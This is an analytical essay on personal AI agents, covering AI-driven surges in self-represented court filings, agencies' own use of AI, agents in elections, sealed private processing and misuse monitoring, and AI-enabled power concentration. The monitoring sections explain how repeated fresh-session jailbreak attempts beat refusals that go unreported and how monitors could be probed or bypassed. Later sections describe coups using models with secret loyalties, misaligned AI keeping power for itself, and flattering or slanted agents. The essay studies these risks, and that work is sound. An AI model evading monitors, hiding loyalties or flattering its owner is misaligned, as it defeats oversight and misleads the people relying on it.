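US federal courts provide some of the best evidence because they record whether each party has a lawyer. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an earlier average of about 23,200. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work.

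These cases took about as long to finish as before, but each involved more activity. In the first six months, cases without lawyers averaged 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on), up from 16.9, and cases with lawyers averaged 22.5, up from 18.2. Docket entries are only a rough measure of a judge's work. But if the work per case in the example rose by 38%, as docket entries did in cases without lawyers, the office could decide only about 72 cases a day, and even 95 filings a day would be more than it could handle.

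*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. Prisoners use the same courts but have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in these cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is weakened by the fact that about nine in ten prisoners' petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise.

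The differences between types of case are more persuasive, and they suggest that AI matters most where paperwork was the obstacle. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%. In appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims, the share fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form and don't allow lawyers.

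Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise, including household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. It also questions the reliability of the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written complaints. An expert at the National Center for State Courts said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that no study had proved AI was the cause, and that filings by people without lawyers also rose around the Great Recession. Debt seems unlikely to explain the rise, because people who fall behind on debts usually end up as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Weaker enforcement could explain some of the jump in 2025, though the share had already risen in 2024. AI probably explains much of the rise, but nobody has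 established how much.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes over dismissal and pay, has had an even sharper rise. It used to receive about 30,000 cases a year, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. In the ten months to April 2026 it received 44,039, according to the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). Its president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause, in a speech quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. This is a judge's inference, based partly on the language of the applications, rather than a measurement. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) says the commission's workload has grown 75% over three years and that it must cut its budget by about 11%, which would leave it with about half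 as much money per unit of work.

A backlog can also grow because tribunals close fewer cases, which partly explains the increase at employment tribunals in England and Wales. Open cases there rose from 45,751 to 68,192 in the year to January 2026, according to BCLP's *Record backlog at the employment tribunal in England and Wales*. The tribunals received nearly 50,000 new cases and closed 19.6% fewer cases than the year before. At their earlier pace, the backlog would have grown by about 16,000 instead of 22,000. didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* relays a report that the tribunals' presidents blamed AI for a 39% rise in claims. Research described in Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) found no unprecedented surge. Both could be right, since claims can rise by 39% and still be below an earlier peak.

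False citations, the best-known problem with AI in court, are becoming less common. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists 2,334 cases worldwide in which someone cited material that AI had invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he credits largely to better AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people without lawyers. The database includes only errors that a court noticed, so it can't show how often AI makes subtler mistakes, such as an argument that hurts the person making it.

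The same mechanism should increase information requests, planning objections and public comments, but this is only a prediction. An agent can write an information request in seconds, while staff may need days to find and redact the documents. Planning officers and regulators are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count letters, so forty separate legal objections from one agent could create more work than ten thousand copies of the same complaint.

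### Would a superintelligent lawyer for everyone make justice fairer?

Zuckerberg's claim that it would is partly about people who can't get legal help now. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person with a claim can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up, and does whichever is worth most to her. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time. A person alone wins 20% of the time and spends effort worth $3,000 on the paperwork, which AI reduces to $300. The expected gains are:

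| Value of the claim | Hire a lawyer | Go alone without AI | Go alone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,700 |
| $5,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | $700 |

Suppose two people have legal claims, one larger than the other. Without AI, the person with the larger claim hires a lawyer and the other gives up. With AI, both represent themselves. The person with the smaller claim can now pursue it. The person with the larger claim saves money but is much less likely to win than with a lawyer.

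Most of the new litigants in federal court seem to be people who wouldn't otherwise have hired a lawyer, because the number of cases with lawyers hasn't clearly fallen. AI brought more people to court without much changing their chances once they were there. Some of them benefited. Shah and Levy found that settlements within six months of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. But dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 to over 2,500, and outright wins remained below 1% of resolved cases.

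*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used vocabulary and sentence patterns to identify which complaints from plaintiffs without lawyers AI had probably written. These contained more legal citations than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may rely more on AI. The people newly suing without lawyers don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Among all plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

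None of these people had a superintelligent lawyer. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in one test of legal agents. A much better lawyer would win more of the good cases. It might also keep many disputes out of court, since two sides that agree on the likely verdict have less reason to go to trial.

Good legal advice from a personal agent wouldn't necessarily discourage weak claims. A 1% chance of winning $10,000 is worth $100 on average, so if filing costs $5, a loyal agent should recommend filing. If the other side has to pay a human lawyer $2,000 to respond, it may offer money just to end the case. If it has an equally good AI lawyer, responding also costs almost nothing. The judge's time is then the only large expense, and neither side pays for most of it. Universal access to superintelligent lawyers could therefore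 make hearings fairer but also increase the wait for them.

The rise in docket entries on both sides may be the start of such an arms race, though Shah and Levy don't show that either side is reacting to the other. Shah and Levy also warn that federal agencies, the defendants in many of these cases, can't easily add legal staff to keep up.

### When public agencies use AI too

Agencies are starting to automate some of their own work, mostly the steps before a decision. The Fair Work Commission is building an assistant that checks workplace agreements for problems before a human member rules on them, and it is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. The courts service for England and Wales (HMCTS) plans to use AI for transcription and document processing but not for judicial decisions, according to its *Strategic Engagement Group meeting chair’s summary December 2025*.

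Automated triage could go further and reject hopeless claims. Suppose the office that receives 120 claims a day gets 60 good ones and 60 hopeless ones, and its software rejects 90% of the hopeless claims but also 5% of the good ones. Officials then have only 63 claims a day to decide, and the backlog shrinks, but the software turns away three good claims a day, or 750 a year. A person with an agent can appeal at once, while someone without one may assume the refusal was correct.

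People without agents could also wait longer because other people's agents file so many claims, and software designed for neatly structured claims might misread a handwritten letter. Many of these people would be old, ill or poor, and so more likely than most to need help from public agencies.

Some agencies might also let their agents negotiate with citizens' agents, for example over how fast someone must repay a tax debt. In Anthropic's trial, stronger agents got better prices and the people with weaker ones didn't notice. A tax office that bargained could end up giving the easiest terms to whoever had the best agent. Unlike a private seller, it should treat people in the same position alike, so it would do better to publish its rules and have its software apply them, with a human official handling unusual cases.

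### Remedies and who would lose

Filing fees are the simplest way to replace the lost effort as a deterrent. A federal lawsuit already costs $405 to file. In the example above, a person with a $3,000 claim and an AI could expect to gain $300 by suing alone, so that fee would stop her, but not someone with a 1% chance of winning $1 million. Fees discourage small claims more than weak ones, and poor people lose most unless the court waives the fee. A deposit that the court kept only if a claim was frivolous would be fairer, but people would still need the cash up front.

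Proof of personhood would stop one person from filing under thousands of names, which was a serious problem for public comments well before ChatGPT. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. But the check wouldn't stop a million real people whose agents each filed once. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the complaints AI had probably written came from apparent first-time filers, so proof of personhood might do little for courts. It would also hurt people without identity documents and those with good reason to comment anonymously.

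Quotas limit what real people can ask for. British public bodies can already refuse an information request that would take too much staff time, which for central government means more than about 24 hours' work. Such limits hurt journalists, and a quota on appeals would hurt people with several real problems, such as a disabled person who needs to appeal decisions about both benefits and housing.

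Machine-readable procedures reduce the work each case takes without discouraging people from filing. The Fair Work Commission will soon require a machine-readable copy of each workplace agreement. It is also withdrawing paper forms for dismissal claims, except for people who need them for accessibility reasons. People still file about 27% of these claims outside its online portal, and some of them may struggle with the change. Easier filing could also attract more claims. Even so, machine-readable procedures seem the best place to start, because simple forms also help people who have no agent.

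Some proposed rules target the use of AI itself. *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) describes a draft Fair Work Commission rule that would require people to disclose when they have used generative AI in a document. This may encourage checking, but it wouldn't reduce the number of cases, and dishonest filers could ignore it. New York legislators have considered banning AI tools from giving legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. A ban would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, and anyone running an open-weight model at home could evade it.

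Shah and Levy would consider letting judges use AI, or even creating a new court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI. Current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Parties who wanted a human to hear their case would be worse off unless they could appeal to a human judge. But if appealing took no effort, every losing agent might appeal, and human judges would have as many cases as before.

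### Advisers and delegates in elections

Each person has one vote, however capable their agent is, but agents could still change who votes and how they choose. Many ballots include local offices that many voters know little about. An agent could compare the candidates' records with its owner's priorities, explain the differences and remind the owner when to vote. That would help people who now skip these contests because researching the candidates takes too long.

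An adviser used by millions could also sway an election. Suppose 50 million voters consult one company's agents, and slightly slanted answers move one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other. The margin would change by a million votes, and hardly anyone would notice. The company might have a strong interest in the result, as Meta does in elections that affect AI regulation. Researchers could test for slant by switching the parties' names, as they could with brand names in shopping advice, but they couldn't see what an agent told its owner in private after years of learning about her. An agent trained to please might also keep telling its owner that her side was right.

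Campaigns would have their own agents, which could argue with each voter individually. A voter's agent could point out false claims and attempts to manipulate her, as Buterin hopes. But if it blocked all campaign messages, she might never hear an argument that would have changed her mind.

If agents could cast their owners' votes, turnout might rise, and a city could ask residents about every item in its budget. But the secret ballot protects voters partly because they can't prove how they voted. An agent's records could provide that proof, which would make it easier for someone to buy votes or for an employer to demand them. The agent would also vote based on what it had learned about its owner in the past, and she might have changed her mind if she had thought about the question herself.

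Non-binding consultations would avoid the problem of secrecy but not unequal participation. Suppose half of a town's 10,000 residents have agents. If 80% of those residents reply to a consultation and only 4% of the others do, the town gets 4,200 replies, 95% of them from people with agents. The town would learn more by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen residents and following up with those who didn't answer.

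## Can misuse be detected on an instance nobody else can see?

A personal agent may know about its owner's debts, illnesses and marriage, so many people will want the private mode that Zuckerberg has promised, in which nobody else can read their conversations. But most current safeguards against misuse depend on a provider reading them.

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on people's requests and the model's answers. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) writes that a provider that finds misuse may warn the person, restrict the account or close it. US law limits companies' access to people's communications, with exceptions that include user consent, which companies usually seek through their privacy policies. A provider may also tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone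 is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. In March 2025, de Mello Barreto found no clear duty to do so.

Providers often need to see more than one message to detect misuse. A man planning a poisoning might ask twenty questions over a month, each of which a chemistry student could ask. *Auditor in a box*, an essay about monitoring private data, points out that a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect such a series. Such a filter also can't detect a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its refusals) that someone assembles gradually. This is one reason labs usually reserve no-records agreements for companies they trust.

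### How sealed processing works

Meta's version of sealed processing, which uses protected hardware to hide conversations even from Meta, is called Private Processing. It first handled tasks such as summarizing unread WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and a longer white paper, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), describe what happens when someone sends a request:

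1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. Meta's system then picks a machine without knowing who is asking, so an attacker can't easily steer one person's messages to a compromised machine.
3. When the machine started, its AMD processor computed a fingerprint of the software it was loading. The processor now sends the phone a report containing that fingerprint, signed with a key unique to the chip.
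4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. If both succeed, the phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the phone and that machine have.
6. The model reads the message and writes an answer inside the protected part of the machine. The processor encrypts the main memory, so an administrator who looked there would see only scrambled data.
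7. The machine encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps no copy.

The signed report, which identifies the software by its fingerprint, is the main safeguard. Changing even one line of the software changes the fingerprint, so to run a version that copied messages, Meta would have to publish that version's fingerprint where researchers could find it.

Apple and Google run similar systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some Apple Intelligence requests, as the closest parallel to Meta's. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. For users, the systems differ mainly in whom they have to trust, since Meta's users rely on AMD and Nvidia as well as Meta, while Apple's users rely on Apple for the phone, the server chips and the software.

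### What users still have to trust

The report identifies the software but doesn't prove it is safe. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the report would still have looked valid. In another, an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its old report indefinitely to impersonate a genuine machine.

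Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed processing can work, because the problems came from how Meta had built the system, not from the basic idea. But it expects other companies to make the same subtle mistakes.

The hardware protections also have gaps. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia chips it uses don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Someone inside the data center might be able to tap those links, though Meta says nobody yet sells the equipment to do it. AMD's protection doesn't cover some side-channel attacks, in which a program on the same machine infers secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes.

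Users also have to trust whoever controls the chip makers' keys. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that anyone who controlled those keys could produce valid reports for software that no protected chip was running. A government that could force a chip maker to sign false reports might be able to read people's messages without breaking any encryption.

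Meta's public log may not have worked properly at first. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had never been set up. A phone's check gives outsiders little assurance if the log isn't a complete public record, though the finding doesn't show that Meta could read anything. The phone also runs Meta's own app, which has access to each message before encrypting it.

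Even with these weaknesses, sealed processing protects people much better than a privacy policy does. It would stop a curious employee or an ordinary leak of stored conversations. A government with access to the data center might still get in.

### Incognito Chat

Meta launched Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on May 13, 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that other companies' incognito modes let those companies see the questions and answers. Incognito Chat uses Private Processing, accepts only text, and doesn't save conversations. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session.

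The AI chatbot in WhatsApp's incognito mode has safeguards. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that it will steer people toward helpful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting with them (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Users also can't train the refusals away, because Meta keeps the weights.

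Meta doesn't find out when the chatbot refuses a request. Meta designed the system to hide even the amount of data passing between the main program and any classifiers, because the amount might reveal what a classifier had decided. Meta therefore can't warn the police, and it can't close the person's account because it doesn't know whose conversation it was.

Anyone who wants to get around the refusals can therefore keep trying. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working. If an ordinary service closes the account after five attempts, the user has about a 5% chance of success. If the user can start 300 new sessions and make one attempt in each, the chance is about 95%. Meta could limit how many sessions each phone starts, but it couldn't study the successful jailbreaks to prevent the next one.

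The lack of records can also hurt users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private. But he warned that nobody may be accountable for a bad answer, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

An agent has to remember its owner from one day to the next, which Incognito Chat does not do. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that Meta would soon offer a sealed option for Muse. Meta can give up the data because it plans to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on transactions. A sealed agent that could also spend money and run code would be far more useful to a criminal than a text chat with no memory.

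### A monitor inside the sealed hardware

A possible compromise is to put the monitor inside the sealed hardware, where it could read everything but report only what the owner and provider had agreed on. Gloria Z proposes a version of this in an essay she wrote during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to restrict superintelligence development. The essay isn't MIRI's official position.

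Gloria Z argues that misuse can be prevented without giving up privacy. A regulator could require every request to pass through a safety classifier, and the signed report would prove that the classifier was running. If the classifier flagged a request, a second sealed system would decide what to do, under its own privacy rules. Auditors would check the software without seeing the conversations. They could use the same method to check that a government wasn't using AI to spy on people.

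She acknowledges that a report covers only one sealed machine, so an operator could start another on the same hardware without the classifier. By her rough calculation, a data center with 10,000 AI chips could reach a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days by secretly diverting 1% of its capacity. She also thinks today's hardware is too vulnerable for a treaty between hostile governments, which would have physical access to the machines.

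Gloria Z's critics mostly object to the goal. Some think agencies that want to spy on everyone would take over any monitoring system, however private its design, and they say this is already happening in online child protection. Others distrust the hardware because companies have used similar technology for decades to control what people do with their own devices. She agrees that mass surveillance would be one of the worst outcomes, but thinks it is more likely if people believe that safety requires giving up privacy.

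*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the monitored party a formal say. *Auditor in a box* explains the protocol in more detail:

1. The lab and its customer sign a plan that specifies which questions the lab may ask about the conversations and what form the answers may take.
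2. The sealed machine creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a file, but only the machine has the private key that unlocks it.
3. The lab locks each conversation with the public key and stores it. It can't read the stored copy.
4. When the lab wants to check something, it sends the machine a question. The machine rejects any question outside the plan.
5. If the question is allowed, an open-weight model inside the machine reads the conversations and answers it.
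6. A final filter removes anything the plan doesn't allow out.

In the worked example, a lab may ask only what share of a user's conversations are about work. The machine returns the totals and withholds any group smaller than three. A stricter plan could limit each answer to yes or no. The number of questions would still matter, because twenty such answers are enough to pick one person out of a million.

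The paper's protocol could catch the man who asks twenty questions, since the model can read a month of conversations together. But a lab that locks conversations after they happen could read them first. For a personal agent, the sealed software that runs the conversation would have to lock it. That software would also have to attach the owner's identity in a form that the machine releases only with a flag, which Meta's anonymous design doesn't allow.

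There is little evidence that this works. A prototype has run sample plans on real sealed hardware, but nobody has seriously tried to break it, and its public demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties. The most obvious weakness is that the model has to be open-weight so both sides can inspect it, which means a criminal can download the same model and test wordings at home until it overlooks one. *Auditor in a box* suggests picking at random from several models, or letting each side add a secret filter. A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box* proposes using closed models from five auditing companies in different countries, and reporting only what at least three of them flag.

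### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people, because so few people plan mass murder. Suppose a billion people have agents and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people.

| | Planning an attack | Innocent |
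|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by one check | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 980 | about 1,000 |

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is planning anything. Among people also flagged by a second, equally accurate check, the share would rise to about half, but only if the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. Two models reading the same thriller writer's notes might well both flag the writer by mistake.

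Human reviewers could look at a million cases. At ten minutes each, that would take about 80 people working for a year, which Meta could easily afford, but strangers would be reading the private conversations of a million innocent people. If the classifier judged each conversation separately, a billion conversations a day at the same false alarm rate would produce a million false alarms every day, and Meta would need about 21,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

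*Auditor in a box* proposes appeals inside the sealed machine. A wrongly flagged person could correct an error in the data or suggest another question whose answer would clear them. A public record of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept resubmitting in the hope of fooling the classifier. *Auditor in a box* argues that if a flag is wrong, evidence must exist that proves it. This seems plausible for a company that can show that a suspicious name is one of its products, but less so for someone who asked about nerve gas out of curiosity after watching a documentary and whose only evidence of that is the question itself.

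A monitor could still be useful if a flag led to a mild response, such as slowing the agent down, asking the owner what the work was for, or withholding help with a few dangerous subjects. A false alarm would then inconvenience the owner but not bring the police. The monitor could also look for a much narrower set of behaviors than "planning an attack", which should reduce false alarms but would miss more people who are planning one.

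### Who decides what the monitor looks for

A lab can switch a classifier from flagging plans to make biological weapons to flagging political opinions just by changing the description of what to flag. On an ordinary service, users can't see that description. Under the workshop paper's protocol, the lab can't change it without a new signature from the monitored party.

That protection would be fairly strong for a bank that buys AI for its staff, since the bank has lawyers and can switch providers. A person using a free AI agent would probably have to accept a standard plan. If a government ordered every provider in the country to add criticism of the president to the list, people could refuse only by giving up their agents. They could at least see from the public log that the software had changed. That might be enough to stop a democratic government, but a dictatorship might want people to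 know about the change.

The law could also limit what monitors scan for. De Mello Barreto suggests restricting automatic scans to a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Providers couldn't send unflagged conversations to the authorities in bulk, and the police couldn't use what a scan found for any other purpose. An independent board would watch for gradual expansion, and people could sue over misuse of their data. The limit on police use may be the most important of these and the hardest to keep. After a terrible murder, many people would want the police to use whatever the scans had found.

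### Reporting duties and an AI privilege

If one company closes a person's account, that person can open one with another company. One group of scientists in the cases Gounder described did much the same after Claude refused their request. De Mello Barreto therefore proposes a central system through which AI companies could report misuse, including failed attempts, and warn one another.

One model is the US law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires companies to report such images to a national center if they find them but doesn't require them to look. Appeals courts have upheld this partly because the company, not the government, decides whether to search. California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it.

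A company that only has to report what it finds has a reason not to look, and sealed processing is an effective way to avoid looking. De Mello Barreto points to a precedent at Meta, which reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook feeds but can't detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

A stronger law could require providers to keep records, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires of banks. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But people tell AI far more intimate things than they tell a bank. Since 2018 the court has also given more protection to some revealing data that companies hold, such as a phone's location history. De Mello Barreto thinks blanket monitoring of AI conversations might be unconstitutional. A recordkeeping law would also rule out Incognito Chat in its present form. Records that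 only a sealed machine could open might satisfy both the law and most users, if the law strictly limited the questions the machine would answer.

Other people want more legal protection for AI conversations. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Altman responded by suggesting an "AI privilege" and said talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

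Such a privilege would limit what courts could demand, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from reading conversations or using them to sell advertising. Sealed processing does stop the company from reading them, but The Next Web notes that no court has yet tested how Meta's system would stand up to a subpoena. Meta would have no saved conversations to hand over, but a court might order it to start keeping copies. That would require new software, whose fingerprint would have to appear in the public log, so people who checked the log would learn of the change.

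A privilege wouldn't have to protect people who plan attacks. A client who asks a lawyer for help with a future crime loses the privilege for that conversation, and in many US states a therapist may have to act on a patient's serious threat against someone. But these exceptions work because a lawyer or therapist hears what the person says. No human would hear what an owner tells a sealed agent, so a similar exception would have little effect without a monitor inside the agent.

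### Models at home

When an owner runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no outside company handles the conversation, so monitoring on a company's servers cannot detect misuse. The owner can also leave out any classifier meant to flag it. The police might learn what happened by seizing the machine, but they would first need a reason to suspect the owner.

Monitoring hosted agents might push the most careful criminals toward open-weight models, where they would have to pay for the hardware and use somewhat weaker models. They would still have to buy materials or attack real computers, which other people might notice. Monitoring would help most in the months after a lab released a dangerous new capability, before people could download a model that had it. After that, it would mainly catch people who were careless or couldn't afford the hardware, unless governments also restricted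 the release of weights.

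## Is control by a few safer than control by many?

If governments restricted the release of model weights, a few companies and states would hold the most capable models. That would keep dangerous capabilities away from most of the people who might misuse them, but it would give those companies and states far more power over everyone else.

Power is already unequal, though nobody is close to having all of it. Almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections (Hadshar, 2025, *Extreme power concentration*). But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

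### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that treats a coup partly as a problem of expectations, in which military units are more likely to obey a side that seems to be in control. A plotter who looks weak may therefore lose before any fighting starts.

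AI could let a few people seize power without human helpers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. They also worry that a company's staff could train secret loyalties into a model that appears to serve the government. Even without doing either, a small group with exclusive access to the best model could use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

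Secret loyalties would be a serious problem for Zuckerberg's plan. If someone at Meta hid one in a model that a billion people used, power would seem to be spread among a billion owners, but one person could command all their agents, even in the private mode.

A foreign enemy could also hack an automated army and take control of it, or an elected leader could use one to stay in office illegally, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper also warns that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping international rules while it still has the influence to do so.

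Putting AI in a few hands doesn't necessarily make it easier to control. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself.

Governments have long protected themselves by dividing their armed forces among rival commanders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computing works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering. Suppose the army can cut the power to a rogue data center, the courts can order its owner to shut it down, and parliament can switch to another AI supplier. If all three institutions use one company's model to do their work, that company may be able to disable all three safeguards.

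### When a state no longer needs its people

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

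If AI did this work, that reason would weaken. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Police with good enough AI could predict and prevent protests. Nobody would have to plan any of this, because organizations that kept people in charge would lose to faster ones that didn't. Owners of personal agents would face the same pressure. A shopkeeper who checked every order her agent placed might lose customers to one who let his agent run the shop, even if both agents were perfectly loyal.

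*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten their hold on power. It compares a government that would get its money from AI companies to one that gets its money from oil and so has less need of taxpayers.

The record of oil states is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine quote these figures from political scientists who think rulers spend on their people when they see a threat to their rule. Norway has done better than either country, with an oil fund worth over $300,000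 per citizen. Another study found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

So a state can treat people well without needing their work. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. The commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* who welcomed cheap weapons goes further, arguing that economic value never protected anyone by itself, since a slave in a diamond mine is very valuable. But AI could also take away people's ability to threaten their rulers, if it guarded the rulers as well as doing the work.

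Drago and Laine suggest that the share of government revenue coming from taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers could show whether the problem has begun. Corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the rich countries of the OECD in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the AI share reached levels similar to oil's in those two countries, governments would have much less financial reason to care about everyone else.

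### Would owning an agent protect a person?

Drago and Laine's long-term remedy resembles Zuckerberg's. They want agents aligned in detail with individual users, so that each agent's work earns money for its owner. The state would tax that income and so would still depend on people. Drago has a stake in the idea because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach he discussed in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

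But an agent anyone can rent won't earn its owner much. Suppose Maria's agent can do a firm's bookkeeping and costs $1 an hour to run. The firm won't pay her $20 an hour when it can rent the same agent for $1. She can profit only by supplying something the firm can't easily rent, such as her own hardware or her knowledge of local customers. Drago and Laine are counting on owners' judgment, taste and unwritten knowledge. A personal agent is supposed to learn what its owner knows, though, so the provider might eventually be able to sell that knowledge too. Drago and Laine admit that people's economic advantages won't last forever.

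They also worry about price. An AI that could do a skilled job for $20,000 a year would be a bargain for an employer, but most workers couldn't afford it. By the time that system became cheap, richer owners might have a much stronger one. Whether this would matter depends on how much each further increase in intelligence is worth, and they know of no general argument that settles that question.

A strike shows how little bargaining power a small agent provides. If people do all the work in an economy and a tenth of them strike, output falls by roughly 10%. Now suppose machines do 95% of the work, and agents running on people's own hardware do 2% of the machines' share. If a tenth of the people strike and switch off their agents, output falls by

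(5% × 10%) + (95% × 2% × 10%) ≈ 0.7%.

If people's own agents did half of the machines' work, the same strike would cut output by about 5%. Agents running in Meta's data centers wouldn't add to this loss, because Meta could sell the idle compute to somebody else. Owning an agent therefore gives people bargaining power mainly if they also own a large share of the world's compute.

Agents could still help people use the power they have. A tenant's agent could find the landlord's 200 other tenants and draft an agreement that they all accept, which would normally take months. Drago and Laine also imagine a service that reads public records and works out which companies lobbied for each change to a bill. An agent might help someone start a business, claim a benefit or challenge an illegal eviction. This help is valuable as long as courts obey the law and elections decide who governs. If a ruler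 canceled an election, an agent could tell its owner that this was illegal, but it couldn't force the ruler to hold the election.

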